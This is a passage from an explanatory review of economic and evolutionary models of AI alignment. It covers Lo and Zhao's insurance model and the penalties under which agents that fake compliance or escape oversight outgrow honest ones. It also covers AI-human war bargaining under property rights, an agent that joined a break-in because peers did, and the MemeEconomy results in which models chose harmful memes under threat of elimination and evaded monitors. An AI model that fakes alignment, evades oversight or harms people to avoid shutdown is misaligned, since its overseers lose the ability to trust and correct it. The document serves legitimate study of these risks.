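The economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that human work adds something, while humans need it to add more than n. Competition between AIs for human partners bids up the human share, but no AI will bid more than human help is worth.

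Some very unequal partnerships in biology, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion once it could manage without it. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and cars replaced them.

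Some scholars want to give AIs rights to own property and make contracts. These rights would keep an AI honest only while it gains more from trade than from breaking its agreements. After that, the law would protect humans only if something enforced it. The enforcer could be another AI, which would have to care about humans, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

The most serious objection is that growth could greatly reduce the share of resources humans need. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, humans would need only 1% of them to keep their old standard of living (n = 1%). Even a fully independent AI could then accept an agreement that kept humans above that standard if they could otherwise reduce its output by 2%. Mohseni agrees that growth lowers the alignment humans need. If the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power and resources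 are three times as productive in human hands, the AI must give human welfare a weight of about 0.90 when its capability is 10, and 0.999 when it is 1,000. If human productivity keeps pace with AI's capability, the required weight stays at about 0.73. The units of these weights are arbitrary, but the contrast shows that near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's use for extra resources keeps growing faster than humans' use for them. An AI that can get all it wants without taking anything from people could also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts this too, but notes that an AI could hurt people without violence by outbidding them for land and energy.

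### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao start from the risk that one failure stops a whole lineage at once, and someone then has to restore it. If people mainly restore the copies that have served them, serving people works like insurance. The lineage grows more slowly in ordinary times but recovers better after a disaster.

This can be worthwhile because growth compounds. As in Harris's model of self-designing AIs, the lineage with the highest geometric mean growth wins in the long run. Lo and Zhao use an equivalent measure, the average logarithm of growth, since logarithms turn the product of a lineage's growth factors into a sum. A single growth factor of zero wipes out everything a lineage has gained.

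*Alignment by Socialization*, a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), gives a simple example. In 80% of generations the environment rewards copies that complete their task, and in 20% it rewards copies that follow a rule of conduct. Copies that make the wrong choice leave no descendants. A copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, even though its copies then succeed only 68% of the time on average.

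The underlying model of choice comes from earlier work on human behaviour, including *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012). Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it lowers average success in return for steadier growth. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) reserves the term "insurance" for precautions that raise average success, such as the extra fat a small bird stores in winter.

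In Lo and Zhao's model, a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. Each copy either serves humans or spends everything on replication. If people help only with restoration, the fastest-growing lineage serves humans this fraction of the time:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Here, s means targeting accuracy, not the survival cost in the growth accounting.

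| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | chance per generation of a failure that hits the whole lineage |
| c | share of its resources that a copy gives up by serving humans |
| s | targeting accuracy: people help an aligned copy with probability s and an unaligned one with probability 1 − s |
| r | 2s − 1, the difference between those two probabilities |
| hH | new copies that human help provides after a failure, for each copy helped |
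| hA | new copies that the lineage can restore by itself, per copy |

The first term, the value of the insurance, rises with the risk of failure and falls with the cost of alignment. The second subtracts the value of help that reaches unaligned copies by mistake, and the third subtracts the value of self-repair. With a 2% risk of failure, a 10% cost of alignment, perfect targeting and no self-repair, the share is 0.02/0.1, or 20%. If targeting is 90% accurate instead, r is 0.8 and the share is 0.2 − 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 8%.

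| Targeting accuracy, s | Share with no self-repair | Share with self-repair at 10% of human help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

When targeting is less than about 85.5% accurate, selection favours no alignment at all, even in a lineage that can't repair itself. With perfect targeting, alignment disappears once self-repair reaches about 20% of what humans provide.

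A lineage that serves people a fifth of the time isn't aligned in the usual sense, because an aligned agent is supposed to keep to its limits all the time. In this model, a lineage that always serves people grows 10% less in each ordinary generation than one that never does. There are 49 ordinary generations for every failure, so the aligned lineage falls behind by a factor of about 175. It catches up only if each failure hits the unaligned lineage 175 times as hard, which requires targeting accuracy of 99.4%. The same threshold applies if all the copies in a lineage act alike, since the lineage then can't mix the two behaviours.

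At a 2% risk of failure per generation, a lineage lasts 50 generations on average before a failure, or between 12 and 50 years. An unaligned lineage could therefore dominate the market for decades before its lack of insurance mattered. Long-run growth also doesn't fully determine survival. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 individuals with the same long-run growth rate and found that their chances of lasting 100 generations still differed. Which strategy survived best depended on how long the simulation ran.

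### Rewards in ordinary times

People don't have to wait for a disaster to favour aligned agents. They can also give them more data, hardware or capital in ordinary generations. Let B be the reward to each copy that people choose to help, as a fraction of the resources it normally earns for replication. Selection then favours full alignment if targeting is better than chance and

rB ≥ c

Lo and Zhao compare this with Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals help relatives when the benefit times the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. Here, targeting accuracy takes the place of relatedness. When alignment costs 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough at 90% accuracy, and a reward of 50% is enough at 60% accuracy, which would be useless for restoration alone.

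Rewards are therefore much more robust to mistakes, but poor targeting makes them expensive. In a fully aligned population, people would pay out 11% of the AI's ordinary earnings if targeting were 90% accurate, and 30% if it were 60% accurate. With perfect targeting, a smaller reward of 5% also helps, covering half the cost of alignment and raising the aligned share in the example from 20% to 40%.

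### How the advantage wears away

A lineage can spend resources on its own recovery instead of on serving people. In the example with 90% accuracy, if human help provides one new copy after a failure, each unit of growth spent on alignment yields eight units of restoration. If backups and spare servers yield more than eight, selection replaces alignment completely instead of settling on a mixture. Both provide the same protection, so selection always favours the one that provides more of it per unit of growth. Weights are cheap to store, so a lineage could probably insure itself against software faults for much less than against losing its data centres.

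Growth can erode alignment even if self-repair never improves. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and a lineage's self-repair starts at 2% of the human help available per copy. Once there are ten times as many copies, each can expect a tenth as much help. Self-repair then equals 20% of that help, and the aligned share falls to nearly zero. If lineages can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears for good. This argument is stronger for hardware than for software, since one software patch can repair any number of copies. Lo and Zhao assume such unlimited restoration in another version of their model.

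People may also stop targeting, because checking which AIs are aligned takes effort and people who never check still benefit from better AI. In the example, at least 71% of helpers would have to target perfectly, with the rest helping at random, before selection favoured any alignment. If checking brings no private benefit, fewer and fewer people do it until targeting disappears. With some private benefit, targeting can survive once enough people do it, because more targeting produces more alignment, which increases the return from checking.

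Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among humans, in which people who check leave fewer descendants. That seems too slow to matter, since they estimate that AI goes through 25 to 120 generations for every human one. But free riding can happen without genetic change, because a company can immediately skip its checks if its competitors pay for theirs. A government can also require everyone to check.

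Reliable AI could also weaken people's ability to impose sanctions. In an extension of the model, people who can work without AI produce less in ordinary times but do better when AI fails. If AI has a 3% chance of failing in a human generation and independence reduces output by 30%, selection favours people who stay independent only 10% of the time. The less often AI fails, the less reason people have to keep the skills and equipment they would need to control it.

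Alignment that people established by force may fade after they lose control. If alignment then reduces growth by 5% and brings no targeted help, a fully aligned type shrinks by a factor of 13 relative to an unaligned one over 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. Alignment fades much more slowly if accurate targeting continues. In three such simulated cases, the aligned share averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, and the median time to approach its long-run level ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. People could therefore mistake a slowly declining population for a stable one.

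Training can also undo an individual agent's good conduct. In Brennan and colleagues' model, agents learn from people's rewards how to weigh completing tasks against following rules. Later training that rewards only completed tasks pushes them back toward ignoring the rules. More experience with people makes what they learned harder to undo, but an agent that gradually forgets its past loses much of that protection.

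### When heavy penalties favour faking

In Mohseni's model, a larger expected sanction is always better for alignment, but in Lo and Zhao's model a penalty can be too large, because evaluators sometimes punish aligned agents by mistake. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI. The self-directed type ignores people and risks the penalty, while the compliant type gives up 10% of its growth to behave well. The display type gives up 15% to look aligned without being so, and the escape type gives up 20% to replicate where people can't penalise it. Evaluators misjudge self-directed and compliant agents 10% of the time. Under a 30% penalty, an agent judged unaligned loses 30% of its offspring.

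| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest-growing type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | display |

The entries are growth relative to an unpenalised self-directed agent. At a penalty of 90%, evaluators' mistakes reduce compliant agents' growth by another 9% on average, which is enough for agents that fake compliance to grow faster. Compliant agents grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

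Better evaluation removes the upper limit on the penalty. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, compliance beats faking even at a penalty of 100%. Raising the cost of faking helps in the same way. But if faking costs only 11%, no penalty favours compliance at the 10% error rate, and if faking costs less than behaving well, no penalty favours compliance at any error rate. A regulator who finds many agents that pass the tests while misbehaving should therefore improve the tests before raising the penalties.

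### Some alignment may be too little for humans

Selection favours the amount of alignment that makes a lineage grow fastest, which may be less than humans need. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AI becomes more abundant. If these effects can become arbitrarily large, the aligned share humans need in the long run is

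harm/(benefit + harm)

with each measured per unit of AI activity. When benefit and harm are equal, humans need half of all AI activity to be aligned. With perfect targeting and self-repair at 10% of human help, selection in the earlier example provides 10%. Humans could then keep growing only if aligned activity did about nine times as much good as self-directed activity did harm. Otherwise their numbers shrink toward zero, provided that AI can outgrow them without their help.

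An AI population that depends on humans to repair it is less dangerous than one that can repair itself, because it declines as they do. As humans become fewer, each failure destroys more of the AI population, so it does less harm and humans can recover. A decline in human numbers doesn't limit AI lineages that can recover on their own in this way.

The outcome can also depend on luck. In one set of simulations, a larger human population could provide more help, which favoured greater alignment, which in turn helped the human population grow. Across 1,000 runs from the same starting point, alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations 52% of the time. Lo and Zhao show two runs in detail. In one, five early failures slowed the AI population enough for humans to succeed. In the other, there was only one early failure, and the AI population grew too fast.

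They also drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters for lineages with no self-repair. Selection favoured enough alignment for humans in 2.4% of them. That share rose to between 5.5% and 20% when they made one of the four main assumptions more favourable, and to 99.7% when they made all four more favourable. Rewards of 20% in ordinary times raised it from 2.4% to 36%. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, since nobody knows the real parameters, and human population growth is a crude measure of how well people are doing. Still, the comparison suggests that regular rewards matter more than help after rare disasters.

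### Where the two models differ

| | Mohseni | Lo and Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of alignment | share of resources left to humans, x | share of resources spent serving them, c |
| What makes alignment pay | sanctions on unaligned variants | help after failures, rewards and, in one version, penalties |
| Mistakes | monitors miss some unaligned variants | people also fail to help aligned copies, or penalise them |
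| Failures that hit a whole lineage | none | central to the main result |
| Result of selection | one variant takes over | a lineage that mixes both behaviours can win |

Lo and Zhao find that, with no failures, no rewards and perfect evaluation, alignment pays if the penalty exceeds c. Mohseni's condition gives the same result when monitors detect every unaligned variant. In both models, alignment pays only if people treat aligned AI better than unaligned AI by enough to cover the cost of alignment. A benefit that reaches every AI equally, such as people having more money to spend on compute, doesn't give the agents that produced it a competitive advantage.

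Success or failure depends on numbers that are mostly unknown. No one has measured the rate at which agents outside human control are removed, and Lo and Zhao have no record of lineage-wide failures from which to estimate p. A high p would favour their insurance argument, while regular sanctions could work even if such failures never happened.

Neither model covers owners in much detail, although most agents have one. A company can almost perfectly distinguish its own agents from other people's, and it restores its own after a failure. This gives company-owned agents an advantage over self-funding agents, which have nobody to restart them. But the company restores its agents because they make money, and it may never check whether they are aligned. When two companies' agents compete, human help favours the aligned ones only if the owners or their customers can recognise alignment and are willing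 to pay for it.

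## Do aligned agents gain from trust and cooperation?

Clients may pay more for an agent they trust. In the growth accounting, the unaligned population's lead disappears if its revenue falls 9.5% below the aligned population's. A client who loses the whole fee whenever a seller cheats would pay 10% less to a seller who cheats on one job in ten, which is enough to cancel the lead.

Trust also makes some trades possible. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a buyer and a seller. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gains 3. If neither does, each gains 1. If only one keeps the bargain, the cheat gains 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so they don't trade, and together they gain 2 instead of 6. A buyer who has to pay first will do so only if she thinks the chance of delivery is more than one in three.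 An agent that clients know to be reliable therefore wins sales that one they distrust loses. It may also save money on deposits, insurance and disputes.

Courts can replace some of this trust. In the same example, an enforceable contract cuts the cheat's gain from 5 to 2, so both sides do best by keeping their promises. Today, such contracts mostly help agents with owners, because a client can sue the owner, whereas a self-funding agent has no legal standing.

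Honesty with clients is only part of alignment. An agent can deliver every job on time while keeping all its earnings and evading shutdown. An agent gains economically from the other parts of alignment only if someone rewards them.

### Trading only with agents that share

Chassang asks whether the agents themselves could do this by refusing to trade with any agent that doesn't share with humans. In the farming game, where sending beer to humans slows an agent's expansion, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. Each period, every barley farmer meets a random hops farmer, and they can brew beer only if both agree to trade. Before deciding, each sees the other's constitution, the written principles that guide it.

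An altruist shares with humans and trades with everyone, so selfish farmers outgrow it and altruists die out. An enforcer also shares with humans, but it refuses to trade with farmers who don't, so a lone selfish farmer among enforcers can't brew anything.

Enforcers are vulnerable because nobody punishes a farmer who shares but stops refusing selfish partners. That farmer loses nothing and gains extra trades with selfish farmers. As more farmers drop the rule, selfish ones find partners again. A further rule against trading with these lax farmers has the same weakness, because nobody punishes a farmer who drops the new rule. Chassang proves that any finite chain of these rules can unravel.

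A "norm enforcer" avoids this with a rule that refers to itself. It trades only with partners who have all of its rules, including this one, so a farmer who drops any rule loses all trade with norm enforcers. If x is the share of beer that norm enforcers send to humans and u is the selfish share of the population, the two types gain farms in proportion to

norm enforcer: (1 − x)(1 − u)

selfish farmer: u

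With x at 50%, this gives:

| Selfish share, u | Norm enforcer | Selfish farmer | Selfish share then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.10 | falls |
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | stays the same |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | rises |

The tipping point is (1 − x)/(2 − x), where x is the share of beer that goes to humans. This is always below half, so fewer farmers have to change type to tip a norm-enforcing population into selfishness than to tip it back. Chassang shows that if farmers change type at random, but rarely, a population of N farms spends (1 − x)^(N − 1) times as long enforcing the norm as it spends selfish. With 100 farms and only 10% of beer going to humans, the population enforces the norm about 0.003% of the time.

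That result describes the extremely long run. In the same example, the chance that a single selfish farmer takes over a norm-enforcing population is less than one in a billion billion billion. If mutations are rare, norm enforcement could in practice last indefinitely. The danger is that many farmers could turn selfish at about the same time, for example if a developer changed thousands of copies in one update.

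Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" norm enforcer, which enforces and shares only when its own type has a large enough majority. If it never shares more than half of its beer, it can start refusing other types once pragmatic farmers make up half of the population, but it must share nothing with humans until they make up two-thirds. Under these rules, it never gains farms more slowly than a selfish farmer. If mutations are rare, the population spends at least half of its time fully pragmatic, during which humans receive their full share. But when pragmatic farmers are in the minority, nobody can tell them from selfish ones by how they act.

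### What happened when language models ran the farms

Chassang also had an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, run 100 farms for 100 rounds, with ten runs for each starting constitution. The game replaced 40 farms per round, and each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won it. Each round, the model had a 25% chance, separately for each farm, of rewriting one of the farm's principles from scratch. Every farm then revised its constitution to record what it had learned, such as which seeds grew best.

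All four constitutions started with a rule to return at least half of the beer to humans. The pragmatic one lowered this to 30% when the trading partner did not commit to sharing, and relaxed its trading rules when average sharing in the population fell below 40%.

| | Altruist | Enforcer | Norm enforcer | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades completed | 99% | 92% | 76% | 77% |
| Beer produced | 17,016 | 15,787 | 13,034 | 13,162 |
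| Beer sent to humans | 2,371 | 3,412 | 3,472 | 4,334 |
| Share sent to humans | 14% | 22% | 27% | 33% |

Norm enforcers shared a larger fraction of their beer than simple enforcers did, but humans received hardly any more beer because refused trades reduced production. Humans received 83% more under the pragmatic constitution than under the altruist one. The four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten runs each with Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

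Sharing declined over the run under every constitution. By the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions were sending humans only about 6% of their beer. The pragmatic farms shared more throughout. Few farms became openly selfish. More often, their commitments to sharing became weaker or more conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds. Many farms were still refusing trades at the end, so the boycott partly continued even after the sharing it was meant to protect had declined.

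Some of this decline may come from random rewriting rather than competition. Each constitution has ten slots, and any given slot is randomly rewritten in 2.5% of rounds. Even if sharing put agents at no disadvantage, a sharing rule would have only about an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds without being rewritten. The differences between the constitutions are better evidence about selection, since the same rewriting affected all of them.

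### How unaligned agents could get around a boycott

The boycott works in this game because the farmers can't choose whom they meet. If selfish farmers could arrange for more than a fraction 1 − x of their meetings to be with one another, even a tiny group of them would outgrow norm enforcers. They would need more than half of their meetings to be with each other if norm enforcers send half of their beer to humans, and more than 90% if norm enforcers send 10%.

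Unaligned agents could also build a separate economy. In human societies, groups that punish cheats often do better than other groups because their members cooperate more. Chassang notes that sharing with humans has no such benefit for the agents, because it slows the whole group's expansion. The pragmatic farms put 40% less beer into expansion than the farms that started as altruists and had mostly stopped sharing. This did not hurt the pragmatic farms in the game, where the number of farms is fixed, but it would matter if a self-sufficient selfish economy were growing alongside theirs.

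A boycott would therefore work best where unaligned agents need something that only aligned agents or their owners sell, such as advanced chips, cloud servers or the best models. It would do little to hurt a company that produces everything it needs. Chassang accepts that agents can't discipline one another if production becomes heavily concentrated.

Agents must also be able to tell who shares. Anthropic publishes the constitution meant to guide its Claude models, but outsiders can't easily check that the models follow it in every decision, and a thorough check might expose trade secrets. Chassang suggests that agents could judge one another by their past choices instead. To follow the pragmatic rule, agents also need an accurate figure for how much the whole population shares.

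Agents might also check each other by reading source code, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents*. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself could then do so safely even in a single exchange, without a court or a reputation to protect. This resembles the norm enforcer's rule about itself. But unaligned copies of one model could use the same method to find each other, and reading a neural network's code doesn't reveal what it will do.

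### Identity, records and imitation

Human markets depend on institutions that people rarely notice, such as legal names, company registers and credit records. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents will need equivalents. One option is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that answers for its actions. This would shut out self-funding agents or force them to find someone to front for them. But courts seldom hold people liable for things they couldn't foresee or prevent, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" won't foresee many of the things it does.

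The other option is to treat agents somewhat like corporations. An agent could sue and be sued in its own name and would hold assets that a court could seize. This would let self-funding agents into the market on nearly the same terms as their competitors.

Either system could keep records of past conduct, but Hadfield and Koh doubt that longer records are always better. A permanent blacklist might ruin an agent for one accident, and long favourable records might draw all the business to a few established sellers. Agents might also falsify their records. In a model that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down if very long-lived agents can do this, though it sometimes survives among agents with shorter lives. If agents could sell their records, an unaligned agent could buy a good one.

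Even an accurate track record doesn't distinguish an aligned agent from an unaligned one that behaves well for profit. Suppose a good record brings in an extra $10 a month and takes a year to rebuild, so losing it costs $120. An unaligned agent will then work honestly whenever cheating would gain it less than $120, and will earn the same premium as an aligned agent, but it will cheat when a client trusts it with $500. The aligned agent therefore has an advantage only in high-stakes work, such as managing large accounts, where clients have to judge it on more than its record.

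The threat of shutdown makes this problem worse, because a good reputation is worth less to an agent that expects to be removed soon. If people remove 10% of unaligned agents a month, an unaligned agent can expect to last only ten months. An agent that expects to be gone next month has no reason to protect its reputation.

### Would legal rights make unaligned agents trade peacefully?

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) proposes to remove this threat by letting unaligned AIs pursue their goals openly within the law. They would then have less reason to deceive people or escape. An AI that wanted only paperclips, for example, could earn money and buy them.

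Salib and Goldstein make the case with game theory. Today a company owns its AI and will want to switch it off or retrain it if its goals are not quite right. The AI therefore has reason to resist, and people have reason to strike first. In their model, humans and AIs each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave one another alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

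A right not to be switched off doesn't reliably solve this, because every gain for the AIs is a loss for humans. To keep the peace, humans would have to leave the AIs more than 1,000 and still get more than 3,000. They can divide 5,000 that way, but no division would work if a lone attacker could win only 3,999. The AIs would also expect humans to take the right back once it became a burden to them.

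Rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages are different because they let humans and AIs make trades that benefit both. If the trades continue for long enough, their total value exceeds what either side could seize in a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even then, since a side that expects an attack should attack too. They hope that granting these rights would show the AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

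Mohseni's objection still applies, because this peace lasts only while trade is worth more than defection. Salib and Goldstein agree that the incentive fails if human work is no longer useful to AIs, or if keeping people alive uses energy that an AI values more than their labour. It could also fail if an AI coordinates with many copies of itself, so Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to reproduce. But they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it could ignore both the losses from a war and the benefits of trade.

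Their own bargaining example suggests that humans could do badly long before then. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40% from fighting and should accept any peace that gives it more. Suppose instead that the AI has a 90% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 5%. The AI then expects 85.5% from fighting, so it won't accept a peace that leaves humans with more than 14.5%. Both sides still prefer peace, but humans end up with little.

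AIs might also respect human property to protect their own. *The case for AI property rights* argues that if a coalition of AIs robbed humans, each member would fear being robbed next, and AIs in general would work and invest less. This fear would restrain them only if they saw humans as owners like themselves. Settlers in North America, for example, took land from its original inhabitants while courts protected the settlers' own titles.

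Legal rights would give unaligned agents a reason to keep the peace, but could also help them win the market. The mild burdens assumed earlier for an unaligned agent came to 22.4 per unit of compute. Legal standing would remove the 5 for unpaid bills and probably the 6 for more expensive compute. The unaligned population would then grow by 5.7% a month before removals instead of 3.5%, faster than the aligned population's 4.5%. Salib and Goldstein's ban on unsupervised copying would limit this growth if governments could enforce it.

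Property rights could strengthen the demand for aligned AI in another way. *The case for AI property rights* points out that if AIs owned their wages, a company could recover the cost of training an AI only if the AI chose to share some of its wages with the company. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that want to pay them back.

### Aligned agents that follow a misaligned majority

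A client who pays extra for an aligned agent may not get aligned behaviour once that agent works with others. Chassang notes that in the Hugging Face break-in, one agent recognised that the attack went beyond its task but carried on, partly because "peers" were "doing it". Another saw the same activity on the agents' message board, judged it unethical and refused to take part.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this kind of influence in nine language models. They gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions, such as globalism and nationalism, and repeated this for 100 pairs. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose again, with no memory of its own earlier choice. Its chance of choosing opinion A closely followed

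½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where m is the share of the group for A minus the share for B, h is the model's own bias towards A, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

For example, when β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If everyone else supports B, it chooses A only 4% of the time. A large group that starts with unanimous support for B therefore settles at about 94%, even though every member leans towards A.

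Such a trap was possible for about 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and with a Gemini model, and for about 30% with GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their minds, then later removed them. On one question about gender, 35 of these agents permanently changed the view of a group of 50. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 had no lasting effect. In some other cases, adding less than 10% of the group's size was enough.

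"Misaligned" here only means that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split, and the choices include cats versus dogs. The agents had nothing at stake and didn't argue with one another. A model that gives in on a choice like that may still refuse to help with fraud.

Later experiments suggest that conformity depends heavily on the task. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents from eight models private beliefs and let them watch a group conversation. Three of the models conformed more than 83% of the time without being told to fit in. But *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that when models could reliably solve a task, they gave in to a wrong majority only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's classic experiment. Models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest. So an aligned agent is probably most reliable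 when it can check the answer itself and least reliable on questions of judgement.

### Can one cooperative agent change the others?

Agents can also influence each other to behave well. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a "seed" agent to argue for cooperation and placed it in a team with four ordinary copies of the same model, Qwen3-14B. Two teams of five played ten rounds, and each team discussed its move and voted before every round. Each team scored 3 if both cooperated and lost 3 if neither did. If only one team cooperated, it lost 6 and the other scored 6. Three rounds counted 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

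One seed raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, and a team of only seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time. Most of the single seed's effect came from its arguments. When Hsing and colleagues let it state its vote but not give reasons, cooperation was only 38%. Some of the effect lasted after the seed left. In teams that had reached 92.6% cooperation with one seed, the rate fell to 64.3% once an ordinary agent replaced it.

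Pairwise trade was harder to change. In Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive, a population of only trained agents completed 91.5% of its trades, compared with 21.6% for untrained ones. Both populations had instructions to exploit others. This shows that the training carried over to a new setting, but not that it spread from one agent to another. Hsing and colleagues tested for spread by mixing seeds into a neutral population. Late in the simulation, neutral agents completed 17.9% of their trades with one another without seeds, 9.7% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, and 55.3% when they made up half.

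None of this shows that a cooperative agent earns more than its rivals. Hsing and colleagues report the two teams' combined score in the team game, where a team that cooperates while its opponent cheats loses heavily. A seed that makes a whole market more honest also benefits every other seller, including unaligned ones that did nothing to help. Agents may also cooperate with one another at people's expense. Hadfield and Koh cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high together, in experiments and in real markets.

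Bad conduct spreads the same way. Hsing and colleagues trained another seed to argue for cheating and placed it among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. Those agents' cooperation rate fell from 62% to 13%. Pairwise trading, which slowed the spread of cooperation in Sugarscape, might also slow the spread of cheating.

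## What happens when AI agents compete in simulated markets?

Researchers can record how much each agent in a simulated market earns and how it earns it. Several groups have used such markets to test whether competition makes AI agents behave worse, and whether worse behavior increases their earnings.

### Harmful memes and the threat of elimination

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played meme investors. In each round, a model read a news article and an online discussion about a real event, such as Will Smith slapping Chris Rock. It then picked a meme about the event and a Reddit community to post it in. Popular posts earned karma, Reddit's points for upvotes. Some memes were harmful, meaning they used slurs, mocked people's disabilities or religion, presented invented claims as fact, or advocated harm. The instructions stated that edgy or offensive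 memes had a 30% chance of being removed, and that a removal would reduce the model's karma.

In the normal condition, a model had to raise its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the survival condition, it started with less than 15,000, had to reach 50,000, and was told it would be eliminated if it fell to 10,000. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in the survival condition, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's share of harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%.

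A follow-up with three of the models traced much of this to the elimination rule. Harmful choices didn't increase with orders to maximise karma aggressively, threatening language, or a higher target. Adding the elimination rule raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the rule was worded calmly. Self-funding agents always face a similar rule.

Sakib and colleagues also ran a tournament in which all ten models worked on the same events and could see one another's karma. If several posted to the same community, each earned 30% less. These are the top five and bottom two:

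| Rank | Model | Harmful choices | Final karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 21.7% | 74,309 |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 21.7% | 71,752 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3% | 68,781 |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 50.0% | 54,465 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 29.2% | 53,231 |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 87.5% | 39,939 |
| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 91.7% | 32,465 |

The three models that least often chose harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that most often chose them finished last. Sakib and colleagues then recalculated each model's score, replacing the result of every harmful choice with the model's average result from a good harmless meme. Nine of the ten models would have earned more karma. Gemma3-27B would have gained about 25,000 but still finished 17,000 behind the winner. Weaker models may also be worse at picking memes and communities.

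### The payoffs behind the ranking

The ranking depends heavily on payoffs that the designers chose. A meme posted to the right community earns 6b, where b measures its popularity, and a harmful meme that moderators remove loses 4b. If they remove a share r of harmful memes, the average harmful meme earns

6b(1 − r) − 4br = 6b − 10br

At a removal rate of 30%, this is 3b, half of what an equally popular harmless meme earns. The harmful memes were slightly more popular, which made little difference. The table gives the average karma from the best meme of each kind in the 98 events. The top row follows from the formula.

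| Removal rate | Best harmful meme | Best harmless meme |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,707 | 5,425 |
| 10% | 4,756 | 5,425 |
| 30% | 2,854 | 5,425 |
| 50% | 951 | 5,425 |

Even without moderation, harmful memes would earn only 5% more on average, so the harmful strategy had almost no chance of winning the tournament by a wide margin, whatever the removal rate. On a platform where outrage made harmful memes twice as popular as harmless ones, the two would earn the same at a 30% removal rate. If outrage increased their popularity any further, harmful memes would earn more. MemeEconomy is better evidence about how agents behave under pressure than about whether misconduct is profitable.

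The agents also chose harmful memes more often after being punished, 63.3% of the time after a removal against 34.5% after a clean round. Part of this gap arises because the agents that chose harmful memes most often also tended to have the most removals. But if each agent had chosen harmful memes at a constant rate, the figures would have been about 50% and 45%, so most of the gap needs another explanation. In a separate test, Sakib and colleagues raised the removal rate to 50% and told the models so. Harmful choices didn't become less common, even though each one then earned only about 500 karma, compared with 3,100 for other choices.

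A penalty that doesn't deter agents can still work through selection. If agents had to spend karma to copy themselves, those that kept losing it would leave fewer copies, whether or not they learned from their losses. Sanctions in Mohseni's model work this way.

Someone has to detect the misconduct first, though. The simulation labeled every harmful meme, but real moderators have to judge which ones are harmful. When Sakib and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to check other agents' choices, it caught a third of the harmful ones, and two other leading models caught half. Reading an agent's reasoning helped less when the agent was under pressure. Models called 81 of 92 memes harmful when shown them on their own, but mentioned a concern about only 49 of the same memes when under pressure in the market. A small model that Sakib and colleagues trained as a monitor was right 97.5% of the time, but its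 input included the label for the type of meme, so it may do much worse without the label.

### Training models to win customers

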